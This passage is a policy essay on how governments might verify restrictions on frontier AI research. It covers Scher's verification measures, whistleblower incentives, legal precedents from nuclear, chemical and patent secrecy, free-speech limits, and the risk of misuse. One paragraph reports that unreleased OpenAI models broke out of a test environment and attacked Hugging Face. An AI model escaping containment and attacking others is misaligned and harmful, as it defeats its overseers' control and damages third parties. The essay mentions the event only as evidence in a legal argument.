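In 2026, Scher listed 28 measures for verifying restrictions on research, without settling which research to restrict. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring organizations that declare themselves, five for checking what known chips do, and three for keeping dangerous methods and models from spreading. The review of large training runs for new methods, described in the previous section, is one of the chip-based measures.

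Scher considers three kinds of violator. Covert state projects may have secret data centers and excellent security. Known developers, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, are competent and mostly law-abiding. The third kind is "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers", whom Scher expects to make progress slowly, through an entirely new approach, or not at all.

Most of the 12 measures for declared organizations assume a company with managers, work computers and an office. Inspectors could put monitoring software on employees' devices or require employees to work in secure rooms without phones. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for high-risk AI organizations. That may be reasonable for OpenAI, but if an auditor costs $250,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for an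 engineer, auditing a university group would cost more than many of its experiments.

Scher relies more on law and reputation to deter less-resourced researchers. Scher guesses that criminalizing certain research would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Researchers who continued for ideological reasons might publish their results, so officials could find these researchers by reading public sources. Considerable progress might still continue after a large fall in effort, because a few contributors produced most of the speedrun's gains and a ban might deter them less than the rest.

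Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects, because they need no new technology and intrude little on people who obey the rules. The draft agreement would protect them from retaliation, void confidentiality contracts that forbid them to report, and offer asylum to them and their families. But whistleblowing works best when many people know about a violation. In a group of three, there may be nobody willing to report it, and if one person did, the other two would easily guess who it was. AI agents would reduce the number of witnesses further, since Scher notes that a secret project will need only compute once AI systems can do most of the research.

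Someone who reports an efficiency gain today may also have no legal protection. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, concerns security vulnerabilities, violations of law and dangers to public safety, according to IFP. A better optimizer is not in itself any of these, so an employee who told the government about one might be disclosing a trade secret.

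### What the precedents show

Scher and MIRI borrow from laws on chemical weapons, nuclear secrets, patents and financial fraud. These laws show that governments have accepted strict controls, including controls on knowledge, but each law depends on conditions that are often missing in computer science.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare relevant activities and lets inspectors interview staff. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which may not refuse. No country has ever requested one, as Scher acknowledges, so the treaty shows that governments will agree to such inspections but not how well the inspections find hidden work. Inspectors of a chemical plant can look for equipment and substances, whereas a new optimizer may be a few pages of code. Its owner can copy the code abroad and delete it in minutes,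 well within the 24 hours that MIRI's draft allows. But researchers tend to keep notes and experiment logs, which Scher expects searches to find.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. An agency then decides what people may publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Some physicists had kept results secret even before the law existed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history according to which they withheld a report that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured carbon incorrectly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Withholding the report may have slowed the German program considerably.

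A rule that made important training methods secret from birth would require inventors to judge immediately whether a method is important. They may not know for years, because its gain at large scale is unknown, whereas a physicist who designs a bomb knows what the design is for. Building a bomb also requires rare material and large facilities even after the design leaks, but anyone with chips can use an optimizer once someone posts it. Scher observes that secrets about algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to protect.

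The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies order secrecy for patent applications that affect national security. These orders can stop inventors from publishing or even using their inventions, and Scher and colleagues report that the agencies have issued hundreds of them on cryptography. The act shows that a government can review private inventions one at a time, but it works through the patent office. Researchers who publish training methods often go straight to a website or a code repository, as Muon's inventors did. A start-up that kept its methods secret instead of patenting them would also avoid review.

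Paid whistleblower schemes have the best record of the four. Since 2010, a program under the Dodd-Frank Act has offered people who report violations of American securities law 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion. Because the reward is a share of the fine, small fines bring small rewards. If a company were fined $10 million for hiding a training method, the informant would get $1 million to $3 million. A student who reported a university lab that was then fined $20,000 would get only $2,000 to $6,000, and would probably lose their career in the field. A government could offer fixed rewards instead. MIRI's draft includes no payments, partly because countries might see them as paying citizens to betray their own side.

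### Free speech and academic freedom

American free-speech law may be the largest legal obstacle to secrecy and review before publication. In the clearest account of this obstacle, Mark and Scher conclude that making AI research secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that stops someone from publishing. Scher reaches this conclusion despite supporting such restrictions. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the government now has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

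Mark and Scher know of only one case in which a court directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published related material, so no higher court ruled on it. The case gives some support to extreme restrictions, but it shows that they achieve little once a second publisher has the information.

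Courts have also given some protection to code. In the 1990s, a mathematician named Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a license to export his encryption program, and a federal court in California agreed that the program was speech. Another court held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, although judges may consider what the code does. Mark and Scher infer from such rulings that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which only a machine can use. The law would then protect a small lab's methods better than a large developer's finished models. It would probably protect university research most strongly and might protect commercial research less.

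Better evidence of danger could change how a court rules. When Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, they saw no demonstration of the kind of harm a court would want. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. That makes the risk from powerful models less speculative, but it still doesn't connect a particular optimizer to immediate harm. A better argument for a monitoring office is that a duty to report a gain doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Forced disclosure can also raise free-speech questions, but they differ from those about censorship.

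Concerns about academic freedom go beyond what courts will allow. Supporters of restrictions can point out that scientists already accept limits. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, biologists followed voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those guidelines concerned organisms that might escape from a laboratory, and biologists could still discuss the underlying ideas. MIRI's draft would also forbid teaching and publishing.

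*Position: EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* (2025) argues that ordinary scientific publication can bring researchers under the EU AI Act despite the Act's research exemptions. Lawmakers could fix this by explicitly exempting the release of small research models.

### Cost and political misuse

Reporting takes time, and small labs have less of it than large companies. If describing one method and its tests takes 16 hours, that is as much labor as METR estimates a speedrun contestant needs to find a 1 percent improvement. A high trigger would limit the number of reports, and the office could accept a published paper and its code in place of a form. Registration, auditors and review before publication would be a much larger burden, which a short form would not reduce.

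Some critics doubt that such information would be worth collecting. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, said that disclosure rules "can backfire" and fail to produce useful information, though he was discussing a proposed federal database of AI threats, not efficiency research. In R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he prefers reports of critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. His objection does not depend on any view about superintelligence, and the sample trigger above gives it some support, since most of what it collected could be noise. But incident reports would reveal nothing about a new training method until someone had used it in a harmful model, which could be too late, depending on how long governments need to prepare.

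A government could also misuse these powers, because a list of researchers, their plans and their unpublished results would help officials who wanted to punish critics or favor a company. Times Higher Education's *Legal research protections urged to prevent US-style ‘damage’* (2026) describes an analysis that found American research still under threat because its defenders have dealt with specific harms without changing the law. In *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research complains that governments and companies hinder independent work on harms such as deepfakes and bias. The coalition surveyed its own members, so its findings may not represent other researchers. Both groups of critics could support AI safety and still worry about giving a government more control over research.

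Scher and colleagues concede that someone could abuse their system, but argue that the alternative is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. This argument persuades only those who expect such a system fairly soon. More practically, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, and Scher adds that an international judge could approve searches. IFP is more cautious, saying that governments should avoid creating any new regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse. For a tracking office, this favors collecting results rather than plans. It also favors recording methods rather than names, so that the office has no list of individual researchers to hand to a later government.

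### Researchers who leave or stop publishing

Strict rules in one country could lead researchers to move to another. MIRI accepts that even a few experts could greatly strengthen an AI program outside its proposed coalition. It would therefore apply the duties to researchers wherever they go, so one who moved abroad to do banned work would still risk arrest. The coalition would also deny chips to countries that did not join and pay for former AI developers to do safer research. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a precedent for these payments. It helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

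These measures are more convincing for large training runs than for small experiments. Denying a country 100,000 chips would prevent it from training the largest models, but a single eight-chip server is enough for many efficiency experiments. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks this would take many years. A duty to report efficiency gains would give researchers much less reason to leave than a ban would, especially if it applied equally to everyone who sold or used a method in the country.

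Researchers can also stay where they are and stop publishing. That would undermine the simplest form of monitoring, reading papers and public code, and make it harder for outsiders to correct exaggerated claims, as Wen and colleagues did for Muon. Secrecy is already a problem for independent researchers. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's survey, 72 percent of the AI researchers called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work.

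Supporters of a halt may accept this loss, because a public record of better methods would also help anyone who breaks the rules. The loss matters more to an office that only wants to track efficiency gains. Such an office could exempt any method that a group publishes with its code and tests. The reporting duty would then fall mainly on companies that keep their results secret, and open groups would have less paperwork and a new reason to stay open. But the exemption would also encourage people to publish methods that help others catch up with dangerous models, so a government that feared catch-up more than secrecy would not want it.
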